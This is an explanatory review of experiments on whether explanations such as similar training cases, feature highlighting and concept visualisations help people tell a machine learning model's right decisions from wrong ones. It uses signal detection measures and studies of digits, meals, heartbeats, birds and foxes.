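# Can people check a machine learning model's decisions from examples and explanations?

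## What checking a model's decision means and how it is measured

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples how to produce an output for a new case. It may label a photograph of a mole "melanoma" or "harmless", predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, or answer a question. Models make mistakes, so hospitals, courts and companies often ask a person to approve or reject an output before anyone acts on it. The European Union's AI Act also calls for human oversight in high-risk uses. To help the person decide, many systems accompany the output with aids such as a few similar cases, the words or pixels that most influenced it, or a paragraph of reasons. Researchers have run experiments for years on whether these aids help people tell right outputs from wrong ones or only make them approve more outputs.

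*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) used one of the simplest versions of the task. A participant sees a handwritten digit and the label that a neural network gave it. Beside it are three images from the network's training data, each with its human-given label, which the researchers' method chose as the closest matches to the digit. In one item, the digit is a 6, the network's label is 0, and the three training images are zeros that look like sixes. The participant rates on a five-point scale whether the network's label is correct.

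The participant can simply read the digit, in which case the three zeros add nothing. Or the participant can ask whether the label makes sense given the neighbours, which is misleading here because the zeros resemble the 6. People who saw such neighbours rated wrong labels as slightly more correct. With other errors, similar cases can help people notice the mistake. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI, which in one item mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The AI displayed four photographs of supposedly similar plates, and a participant who compared them with the churros could spot the mistake.

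### Kinds of explanation

A decision is the output a model gives for one case, such as a class label, a recommendation or an answer. An explanation is anything people see with a decision that is meant to show why the model made it, whether or not it reflects how the model computed it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten earlier datasets, including two in which some explanations did not reflect the model's computation. In one experiment, on beer reviews, some participants saw key phrases that a human expert had marked, next to a label from the model. In the other, on fake hotel reviews, some participants saw a heat map with random values.

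The digit task uses an example-based explanation, which shows known cases resembling the one under review. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) gives a medical version in which a system flags a cancerous mass on an MRI scan and displays older scans with the same diagnosis. Feature highlighting marks the parts of the input that most influenced the decision, such as by colouring words in a review or a region of a skin photograph. A written explanation gives reasons in sentences, and a language model now usually generates it. Language models may also produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the answer. Like other explanations, a trace may be inaccurate, even if it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

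Some material does not fit neatly into any of these categories. In one version of the meal study, for example, the simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised. A confidence score ("84% sure") gives no reason for the decision, but it may well help a person decide when to look harder. Experimenters therefore have to keep the score constant if they want to know what the explanation adds.

The same reasons can also be easy or hard to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which online workers judged an AI's proposed exit from a maze. Turn-by-turn written directions did not reduce acceptance of wrong exits, because following them took as much work as solving the maze. A highlighted path that visibly ran into a wall did reduce it, most of all in the hardest mazes. In easy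 mazes, the highlights had no effect. An explanation seems to help only when checking it takes less work than doing the task oneself, which is not the case in the digit task.

### Three kinds of familiarity

How well someone checks a decision also depends on subject familiarity, which is how well they know the kind of case under review. Ford and colleagues could treat their participants as experts because nearly every adult reads digits fluently. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* added numerals from Kannada, a South Indian language, to compare familiar written numbers with unfamiliar ones.

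Model familiarity is what a person has learned about a particular model by watching it, using it or training with it, for example that it confuses 6 with 0 or errs about one time in four. Familiarity with the explanation format is a separate kind of knowledge. A dermatologist with twenty years of practice may never have read a heat map, and may think a bright patch marks the lesion when it marks the pixels that affected the model's score.

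Experiments often change several of these at once. In the beer-review experiment, participants saw the right answer after every review, with the model's label on the screen, so they could learn about the reviews, the model and its highlighting at the same time. By contrast, in a rearrest-prediction study whose data Berger and colleagues reanalysed, participants learned the true outcomes for the first 14 offenders before seeing any of the algorithm's predictions, so that feedback could teach them only about the subject matter. In a skin-cancer study, the same clinicians judged the same images three times, first alone, then with the model's decision, and last with the decision and its explanation. Any change at the last step may come from the explanation or from practice.

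### Why agreement and trust are not enough

Over-reliance means accepting a decision that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Overall agreement, the share of all decisions that a person accepts, does not distinguish between the two. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much results can differ at the same agreement rate, using a model that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. The two together are right in every case if the person rejects only wrong decisions, but in only a third of cases if the person rejects only right ones.

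Measures of reliance that don't account for whether the model was right are still common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that each had at least one measure able to separate good reliance from bad. Eight of the studies also reported how often people agreed with the model, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer.

Asking people how much they trust the system measures an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, meaning whether they follow the system's decisions or override them. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a clerk in a hurry may follow a program she distrusts, or she may override one she trusts because she is confident in her own judgment. In the meal study, participants trusted the AI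 more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar plates (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 65% of them said so when they compared the two directly. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% with the ingredient lists. This comparison involved only 65 people and a simulated AI, though Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and report the same main results.

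People's confidence is also an unreliable measure of how well they can check a model's decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual pattern puzzles with a model's help. Seeing the model's prediction made them more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy further.

A study of checking needs enough wrong decisions, because if every decision is right, a person who accepts everything gets a perfect score. This is difficult with good models, which make few errors. The network in the digit study was right about 99% of the time, so Ford and colleagues had to collect its errors over several runs. They then varied the share of errors from 3% to 60%, and participants who saw more errors trusted the system less. An error rate high enough to measure over-reliance can therefore change the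 attitude people bring to the task.

A study also needs a decision-only condition, a comparison group that sees the model's decision without an explanation. In the meal study people working alone were right 46% of the time. With the AI's recommendation they reached 68%, and with recommendation and explanation 74%. A comparison of the first figure with the last would credit explanations with 28 points, of which 22 came from the recommendation. (The two comparison groups had only 18 and 19 people, so these are rough figures.)

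### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a person tells a model's right decisions from its wrong ones, regardless of how readily they accept decisions in general. Researchers usually measure it with methods from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for people who watch for a model's errors, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also applies it to monitoring AI systems.

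The picture behind it is simple enough. Each decision leaves the reviewer with some impression of how right it looks. Right decisions look better on average, but impressions vary, so the two groups form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer accepts whatever looks better than some threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), and its symbol is d′, which people read as "d prime":

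d′ = z(acceptance of right decisions) − z(acceptance of wrong decisions)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z of 50% is 0, z of 80% is 0.84 and z of 95% is 1.64. Percentages under 50 give negative values. A person who accepts the same percentage of right and wrong decisions has a d′ of 0, whether they accept a tenth of them or nearly all.

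Response bias measures the threshold. Berger and colleagues write it as c and calculate it as minus half the sum of the same two z values. A negative c means the person leans toward accepting.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a reviewer checks a model's decisions in a task with two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong decision gives the right one. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the right decisions and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right decisions and 80% of the wrong ones.

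| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right decisions | 80% | 95% |
| Accepts wrong decisions | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 74% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | 65% | 57.5% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 30 points | 15 points |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Suppose first that the model is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 64 of the 80 right decisions and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 74 correct answers. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the right decisions and rejects 4 of the wrong ones, which makes 80. This is a success if the company looks only at accuracy, but it would also have got 80 correct answers by accepting every decision without a reviewer.

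If the model is right half the time, the same behaviour lowers her accuracy from 65% to 57.5%. The explanations made her accept more of the model's decisions, and with these figures that raises her accuracy only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time.

Discrimination barely changes, from 0.84 to 0.80, while c falls from −0.42 to −1.24. The gap between the two acceptance rates halves, mostly because of the ceiling at 100% rather than a loss of skill. When a reviewer lowers her threshold for everything, her acceptance of right decisions can rise by only 20 points, while her acceptance of wrong ones can rise by 50. On the bell-curve scale, the two rates rise almost equally, by 0.80 and 0.84 standard deviations. The narrower gap still lowers accuracy, which is exactly 50% plus half the gap when the model is right half the time.

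This reading assumes that both bell curves have the same spread, and few studies of checking have enough data per person to test that. The formula also cannot be used if someone accepts all or none of the decisions of one kind, because z is then infinite. Reporting the two acceptance rates as well as d′ is safest.

In the meal study, the formula gives a d′ of about 1.1 with similar plates and 0.8 with ingredient lists. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they quantify a difference between the two kinds of explanation that was not significant in overall accuracy.

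### Acceptance, influence and complementary performance

A person who accepts a model's decision may have reached the same answer alone, so acceptance doesn't show that the model influenced them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the model's answer when it differs from their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise holds that one can't infer reliance from cases where the person and the model agreed from the start.

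To apply that definition directly, an experimenter has to collect each participant's own answer before showing them the model's. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so at least in part. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real jobs don't require one.

How willing people seem to follow a model's advice can depend on which cases are counted. Berger and colleagues count only the cases where the person first disagreed with the model, about a third of the total. In those cases, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and incorrect advice 20% of the time, so they look stubborn. If every case is counted, including those where the person and model agreed from the start, the same people accept most of the model's advice. The d′ values from the two methods are not comparable.

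Most of these arrangements are meant to achieve complementary performance, where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. Schoeffer and colleagues test only whether the person improves on the model, which is a looser standard. Participants in the meal study met neither standard. They were right 74% of the time with explanations, compared with 46% for people working alone, but the simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

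### What different studies can show

In rating tasks, like the one with the digits, participants rate how correct a decision looks. These tasks are cheap to run and can show that an explanation makes errors look more correct. But participants don't have to act on their ratings, so researchers can only guess whether someone who rates a wrong decision as more correct would also have accepted it.

In a prediction task, people predict what the model will do. Buçinca and colleagues showed 183 people a meal, its true fat content and the AI's explanation, and asked which decision the AI would reach. This tests whether an explanation conveys how the model behaves, but it forces people to study the explanation, which someone with a job to finish may not do. The results did not carry over to people making the decisions themselves. Participants in the prediction task trusted the AI more when it showed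 similar plates, while those who made the decisions preferred the ingredient lists. Asking people to think aloud also changed the results. In a small follow-up where 11 people thought aloud while making real decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task.

In advice experiments, participants see the model's decision and then give their own final answer. Most of the evidence comes from these experiments. With random assignment, a known right answer and a decision-only condition, they can directly measure over-reliance, under-reliance and discrimination. Their weak point is usually the participants, who were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI, and few tracked how reliance develops over time.

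Trials with professionals test people who know the subject on realistic cases, but they have few participants. In one colonoscopy study that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 21 doctors each judged 504 video clips without the model's advice, then again with it at least two weeks later. Laboratory analysis of the tissue provided the right answers. Doctors in such trials know they are in a study, and their answers don't affect any patient's treatment.

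Observing people at work shows how they check a model under real stakes and time pressure, with months of experience using it, but the right answers are often unknown. If reviewers override 5% of a model's decisions, they may be catching every error of a model that is right 95% of the time, or they may be rejecting good decisions and accepting bad ones. To find out, researchers have to establish the right answer for a sample of the accepted cases as well as for the overridden ones.

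## Experiments that explain a decision by showing similar cases

A search program picked the three zeros that participants saw beside the misread 6, and the way it searched helps explain why the zeros were misleading. Its inventors pair this program, which only compares cases, with a more complex neural network and call the pair a "twin system". In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) tested a version for handwritten digits.

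### How the search works

1. The network converts the digit into a list of numbers called features. Each one measures how strongly the image shows some pattern that the network learned in training, such as a closed loop.
2. For every possible label, the network has one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and picks the label with the highest total.
3. The twin system takes the separate products for that label. A feature with value a and weight w contributes a × w, so a pattern that is strong in the image but irrelevant to the label contributes almost nothing.
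4. It calculates the same products for the training images and measures how far each image's list is from the digit's list. This is a nearest-neighbour search, and the closest images are the digit's nearest neighbours.
5. It displays the closest few images (three in the digit studies) with the labels that people gave them.

To see what the weights do, suppose there are only two features and the network has labelled a digit 0. For this label, a closed loop has a weight of 2 and line thickness has a weight of 0.1.

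| | Loop | Thickness | Distance without weights | Distance with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit under review | 0.90 | 0.80 | | |
| Training image A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Training image B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

B is the closer match without the weights because its lines are just as thick, but A is closer with them because thickness hardly affects whether the network picks 0. Real features rarely have such a plain meaning, but the search still finds images that are similar in the ways that counted towards the label.

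The network doesn't look up any training images when it labels a digit. The twin system finds known cases that are close by the network's own measure afterwards, so these neighbours aren't a record of how the network reached its label.

The search also takes its candidates only from training images of the class that the network chose, according to *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025). If the network labels a 6 as 0, the search returns the zeros most like that 6, which make the mistake hardest to notice.

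### Digits with and without neighbours

Kenny and colleagues ran three studies in which people judged right and wrong labels, with or without being shown neighbouring cases, and the share of wrong labels ranged from 3% to 60%. Ford and colleagues reported two experiments on such a twin system in 2020, with 165 and 184 participants. The two papers come from the same group and cover the same range of error rates, so they are better read as one body of evidence than as independent confirmations.

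In the first of the two 2020 experiments, people rated wrong labels 1.82 out of 5 on average with neighbours and 1.62 without. In the second, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. All four averages are near the bottom of the scale, so people still judged these labels wrong. Neighbours raised the averages by 0.2 points or less, which is presumably too little to change whether people would reject these labels.

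Kenny and colleagues found that explanations affected only how people saw errors. If explanations raise the ratings of wrong labels but not of right ones, they make the two slightly harder to tell apart, when they are meant to make it easier. Plausibly, the neighbours made the errors seem more reasonable. After seeing three zeros that look like sixes, a person can understand how the network came to pick 0, and may then rate that label as more correct.

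The effect could hardly have been large, because nearly any adult can tell a 6 from a 0. People who can't read the numerals have to rely much more on the similar examples, so Ford and Keane (2022) went on to compare familiar and unfamiliar numerals.

Participants also rated the system as a whole, and their trust in it depended on the error rate, not the explanations. Once more than about 4% of the labels were wrong, people trusted the system less and rated it as less correct and less reasonable. These experiments provide no evidence that showing similar cases can make up for a weak model.

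People who saw more errors also rated each error as more correct, although they thought worse of the system overall. Wrong labels may stand out less when there are many of them, but the ratings can't show whether this is the reason.

### Heartbeats with fifty neighbours

A small study with doctors suggests the opposite. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 11 physicians and three fourth-year medical students checked a model that sorts single heartbeats on an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, into one normal and three abnormal types. The underlying network was right 98.3% of the time overall but only about 70% on two of the abnormal types, which were rare in its training data.

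Their interface retrieves the 50 most similar heartbeats from the training data, whatever their type, rather than just three examples. It measures similarity by comparing the 32 numbers in the network's last hidden layer. A bar chart shows how many of the 50 belong to each type. A row of dots puts them in order of similarity, and the doctor can select any stretch of the row to see those traces drawn on top of one another. The model's decision is the most common type among the 50, so the neighbours produce the decision. In the digit studies, a separate program looked for similar examples after the model had decided.

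Every participant used three versions of the interface. Each version had 12 heartbeats, of which the model got 8 right and 4 wrong. One version, without neighbours, gave the probability of the model's decision and highlighted the parts of the trace that mattered most according to LIME, a common method that alters parts of an input and records how the model's output changes. Another version showed the neighbours, and the last added an editor that let doctors stretch or flatten the trace and watch the neighbours change.

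| | Highlighting and probability | 50 neighbours | 50 neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right decisions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreed with wrong decisions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Participants accepted about three of the four wrong decisions with highlighting and about two with neighbours. They agreed with right decisions about as often in either case. The formula for d′ gives roughly −0.3 for highlighting, 0.6 for neighbours and 0.4 for neighbours with the editor. A negative value means people were more likely to accept wrong decisions than right ones.

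The participants' comments as they thought aloud suggest how this happened. With highlighting, seven of the 14 leaned towards the right answer and then talked themselves out of it. One doctor started to call a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the model had labelled it normal, and found reasons to agree. With neighbours, a doctor facing a similar error looked at the traces of both types. The model had labelled the heartbeat normal, but the normal neighbours had a small bump called a P-wave, which this heartbeat and the abnormal neighbours lacked. The doctor therefore correctly chose the abnormal type.

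All 14 also said that they gave the model's decision less weight when the overlaid traces varied a lot. A low probability, such as 60%, also indicates uncertainty, but participants struggled to use one because the screen didn't show what the uncertainty was about. When the neighbours were split, participants could often see that the question was whether a P-wave was present, and then look for it themselves.

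The neighbours also sometimes confused people. Some participants disagreed with the neighbours' labels, which came from specialists who, unlike the participants, could see the heartbeats before and after each one. When the neighbours looked nothing like the heartbeat under review, probably because the training data held few heartbeats of that type, participants didn't understand why until the researchers explained it afterwards.

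These figures need a good deal of caution. Fourteen people judged four errors each, giving 56 judgments per version. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and reported no significance test. No version showed the decision alone, so the neighbours may look good mainly because the highlighting was bad. The errors may also have differed between versions, because the decision was the network's most probable type in the first version and the majority type among the neighbours in the other two. "Not agreeing" included being unsure. Participants often wanted more information about the patient before committing to an answer, which is sensible when a heartbeat is doubtful but isn't the same as catching an error.

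### Cases that support the label and cases that conflict with it

The two results may differ because people saw different kinds of cases. The digit studies showed only cases that supported the label. The heartbeat interface also showed cases that conflicted with the label, and the doctors used them to reject errors.

This is an inference that neither study tested. The studies also differ in the number of neighbours, the participants' training and the comparison group, and one measured ratings while the other measured agreement. Thinking aloud may also have mattered, since it changed people's preferences in the meal study by Buçinca and colleagues. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would keep the model, the cases and the participants' instructions fixed, and vary only whether the search may return neighbours with other labels.

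The 2025 experiment by Ford and Keane comes closest to a test. It varied which cases people saw, but all the cases supported the label. The 98 participants, native English speakers recruited online, judged a network's labels for handwritten Kannada numerals. Half of the 36 labels were wrong. One group saw the three closest neighbours from the twin system, and the other saw three images typical of the class the network had chosen.

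To find typical images, the researchers first built a prototype for each numeral by taking the median brightness of every pixel over all its training images. They used LIME and a related method to find the regions of the image that matter most for that numeral. Each training image then gets a score:

score = Σ ‖M ⊙ (N − P)‖²

Here N is the training image, P is the prototype, and M is a mask that keeps one important region and blanks out the rest. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying the mask and the image pixel by pixel, and the sum runs over seven such masks. The system displays the three images with the lowest scores, which are those that differ least from the prototype in the important regions.

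The typical images were further from the numeral under review than the closest neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) but nearer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). People who saw the typical images rated wrong labels at 2.49 out of 5, against 2.83 for people who saw the closest neighbours. Both groups rated right labels almost identically, at 4.33 and 4.35. The typical images therefore helped people notice errors without making them more suspicious of right labels.

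Cases drawn only from the predicted class can expose an error if they make the mismatch visible. An odd-looking 6 resembles a few odd-looking zeros but not an ordinary one. The photographs in the meal study could work the same way, since the plates that the simulated AI displayed as similar looked unlike the churros. Showing cases from a competing class may also expose errors.

The typical images explain the model only to a limited extent, because the formula for the score doesn't include the numeral under review. As written, it ranks the training images in the same order for every numeral with the same label, so people see something close to a reference card for that character. Such a card is very useful to someone who can't read Kannada, but it helps them learn the script more than it helps them understand why the network chose its label. The experiment also had no group without explanations.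 In the earlier digit studies, the closest neighbours made errors look more correct, so the typical images may have helped partly by avoiding that harm.

Conflicting cases aren't a safe remedy on their own. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports that in a bird-identification study by Morrison and colleagues, examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were especially deceptive. Participants may have used the examples as a quick test of whether to trust the AI. This test fails when the suggestion is right but the examples are poor, or when the suggestion is wrong but the examples fit it well. Birdwatching experts in the study were more easily misled by the second combination.

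The labels beside the neighbours may also matter. In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, people saw two neighbours with their true labels and the labels the AI had predicted for them. If a neighbour's two labels differ, the AI got a very similar case wrong, which is direct evidence against its present decision. According to Casolin and colleagues, participants in that experiment were more accurate with these examples than with feature highlighting, though they often found the highlighting easier to use. They were also thinking aloud, so they may have studied the neighbours more closely than people usually would.

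*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the same format for census records, but its participants are language models prompted to behave like people in a user study. The experiment can test whether a model is a good substitute for human participants, but it can't provide new evidence of how people use neighbours.

### Examples compared with other explanations

Casolin and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of styles. They asked 274 people, about half of them psychology students, to name the species of 12 birds. Participants had a reference picture of each species, so they could attempt the task without being experts. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right for 7 of the 12 birds.

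One group saw the AI's suggestion alone. A second saw the picture with highlighting by SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the parts of an input. A third saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, without labels, and a fourth saw those neighbours with highlighting. For 10 of the 12 birds, both neighbours belonged to the species the AI had suggested, so these examples were as one-sided as those in the digit studies.

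| | Decision only | Highlighting | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the AI's suggestion | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy after it | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

People who saw examples, with or without highlighting, accepted correct advice more often than people who saw highlighting alone. They also abandoned their own correct answers more often than people who saw only the AI's decision. Both differences were statistically significant. Compared with seeing only the decision, seeing examples seems to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

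Rough d′ values calculated from these averages fit that reading. They are about 1.0 for the decision-only group, 0.8 for examples, 0.5 for highlighting and 0.6 for both together. The averages are too crude to rank the styles, partly because the researchers entered 50% for anyone who never disagreed with the AI in the relevant way. But they don't suggest that any explanation helped people tell good advice from bad.

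Final accuracy hardly differed between the four groups. All of them ended up more accurate than the AI, which was right 58% of the time, and more accurate than they had been alone. This is complementary performance on average, but the decision-only group achieved it too, so it can't be attributed to the explanations.

The examples did help these participants guess the AI's answer when it was wrong, but that is a different skill from recognising that the answer is wrong. If both neighbours show the same species, a person can infer the AI's answer without learning whether it is correct.

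Earlier comparisons had conflicting results. In Casolin and colleagues' summary, Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people identify wrong advice about images, but highlighting had no significant effect. Wang and Yin found that highlighting helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but examples did not. In a clinical setting, Du and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people accepted recommendations.

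Some of this disagreement may come from treating "examples" as one kind of explanation. Two unlabelled birds of the suggested species, three typical numerals and 50 heartbeats of mixed types give a person very different evidence, so a study that tests only one can't show how examples compare with highlighting in general. Highlighting also varies, and marked words in a sentence are easier to read than marked pixels. The bird study used only one method for each style of explanation, which the paper lists as a limitation.

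### What people prefer

People tend to like explanations that show examples. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed 455 online workers a model's decision with two explanations and asked which explained it better. Five of the six methods compared marked parts of the input, and the other showed nearest neighbours from the training data. The table lists how often workers chose each method when it was one of the two on offer.

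| | Nearest neighbours | Best-liked highlighting method |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 89.6% | 50.8% |
| Spoken words | 70.9% | 48.1% |
| Heartbeats | 84.8% | 42.0% |
| Short texts | 43.7% | 70.4% |

Text was the exception, perhaps because the neighbours had less in common with the original. For a tweet about cooking with a stepfather, the search returned tweets about jogging, shopping and a glee club party, which shared its cheerful tone but little else. The neighbours of an image usually showed the same kind of object in a similar position. Highlighting may also suit text better than images, because a highlighted word means something to the reader, while a highlighted patch of sky may not.

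Such preferences are poor evidence that people can check a decision, as the heartbeat figure shows. Jeyakumar and colleagues expected ordinary workers to know too little about heartbeats to judge the model's decisions, so their attention checks for that task supplied the true label. The same workers chose the neighbours 84.8% of the time. The explanation appealed to them because they could see that the traces looked alike, but most of them couldn't tell whether the decision was right. Likewise, people in the meal study preferred the ingredient lists to the examples, but the lists weren't the explanation that helped them most when the AI was wrong.

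Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, tested whether people do better with the explanation they like. Thirty-two volunteers labelled small, blurry photographs that the researchers had chosen because people or networks often get them wrong. Alone, the volunteers were right 72.5% of the time and the model half the time. After giving their own answer, the volunteers saw the model's answer and an explanation from one of five methods, two of them example-based.

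Volunteers who saw only the method they had initially chosen as their favourite reached 75.7%. Those who saw the methods in random order reached 76.1%, so choosing a favourite brought no advantage. A third group reached 83.4% with a program that learned which explanations led each person to adopt the model's answer. This gain is surprising because the program was designed to get people to agree with a model that was wrong half the time. The experiment had 32 people across three groups, so it needs repeating before anyone builds on the result.

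Explaining a decision with similar training cases also means revealing parts of the training data, a practical drawback that a preference survey doesn't measure. In medicine, these cases are other patients' records. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest anonymising the examples but leave open how much that would harm the explanations.

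## Experiments that test whether people can predict a model or find its faults

People often like explanations that don't help them, so some researchers test what people learn from an explanation. In a prediction test, people study cases and the model's decisions on them, then predict its decisions in new cases. Researchers call a model "simulatable" if people can do this.

### How the prediction test works

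One group studies cases with the model's decisions and explanations. A second group studies the same cases and decisions without the explanations. Both groups then predict the model's decisions on new cases, which come without explanations. If the first group predicts better, it has learned something about the model that carries over to new cases.

Asking people to predict a model's decisions measures their understanding more directly than asking whether an explanation is clear. A clear explanation may describe a rule the model doesn't follow, and someone who believes it will rate it highly but predict badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected both ratings and predictions. When people rated an explanation of a decision about text 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale, their accuracy was expected to change by somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.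 The ratings therefore didn't reliably show whether an explanation had helped.

Hiding the explanations during the test matters because some of them reveal the answer. LIME's, for example, include an estimate of the model's output. The meal study showed people the explanations during its prediction task, so that task gives weaker evidence of what they had learned.

The cases also need to include many wrong decisions, because otherwise people can predict an accurate model by working out the right answer. *ALMANACS* (2023), a prediction test for language models' answers to yes-or-no questions, notes that if a model is usually right, any material that helps in answering a question also helps in predicting the model, even if the method that produced it has no information about the model's internals. Researchers therefore often use sets of cases in which half of the model's decisions are wrong.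 In a task with two labels, someone who always gives the true label then predicts only half of the decisions correctly.

People can predict a model's decisions without knowing which ones are wrong. Suppose a model labels every animal photographed on snow a wolf. Someone who has worked out this rule can predict the label for every such photo, but she still has to tell a husky from a wolf to know which labels are wrong. Knowing the rule does help her choose which decisions to check.

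### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the test with 1,150 online workers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a network's decisions and then predicted its decisions on seven new images. They could look back at the five images while predicting, so that the results depended less on memory.

While they studied, six groups saw feature highlighting, each from a different method, and a decision-only group saw none. Another group saw a heat map that marked the parts of the image likely to catch the eye and had nothing to do with the network, to check whether people do better merely because an extra picture makes them pay more attention. After screening, each of three tasks had about 240 people, or roughly 30 per group.

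In the first task, the network sorted huskies from wolves, but its training images had led it to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second task used leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape, and participants had to find out which details the network used. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a network trained on a large collection of everyday photographs often confused. Half of the network's decisions were wrong in the dog and fox tasks. The researchers didn't balance correct and wrong decisions in the leaf task because they didn't expect participants to know any botany.

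The table gives the share of the network's decisions that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds, for three of the six methods.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative heat map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

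Colin and colleagues give each method a "utility" score, the accuracy of the group that saw its explanations divided by the accuracy of the group that saw only the model's decisions. Grad-CAM scores 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34 on huskies and wolves. The uninformative heat map scores close to 1 in every task, so extra attention from participants doesn't explain the gains.

The best method depended on the task. Grad-CAM marks broad regions, which suits a network that relies on the background. Saliency marks individual pixels where a small change would most affect the network's score. Colin and colleagues suggest that marking individual pixels breaks a large patch of snow into scattered dots but works well for the veins or edge of a leaf. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over many slightly altered copies of the image and was the only method that helped significantly in both tasks.

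No method helped with the foxes. Five of the six groups with highlighting did slightly worse than the decision-only group, though the differences were not significant. The fox task was the closest to checking an ordinary model, because the network had no planted flaw and participants had to work out why it made mistakes.

One possible reason for the failure was that some heat maps might not reflect what the network used. To test this, the researchers deleted the most highlighted pixels and measured how far the network's score fell. Methods that did well on this standard measure were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. The complexity of the heat maps, which the researchers estimated from how well the images compressed, didn't explain the failure either.

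Their preferred explanation is that highlighting shows which part of an image the network uses but not which feature of that part it responds to. If a heat map marks a fox's ears, people still don't know whether the network responds to pointed ears or to broad ones. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted patches of the two classes looked, and in the fox task they were very similar for all six methods. The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all of the data. Integrated Gradients, another of the six methods, significantly helped people with the leaves, although its highlighted patches were as similar there (0.411) as any in the fox task (0.410 at most).

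### Showing what the network responds to

If that explanation is right, people should do better when they also see what the network responds to. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tried this with "concepts", which are visual patterns that recur in images with the same label. Their method cuts such images into crops and records how strongly each crop activates the network's features. It then splits this table of activations, A, into two smaller tables:

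A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, a combination of features that tend to be active together. Each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one crop. The method also estimates how much the network's output depends on each concept by weakening concepts at random and recording how the output changes. People see the crops in which a concept is strongest, along with a heat map of where it appears. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow. A heat map alone would have marked only the astronaut's legs and the ground.

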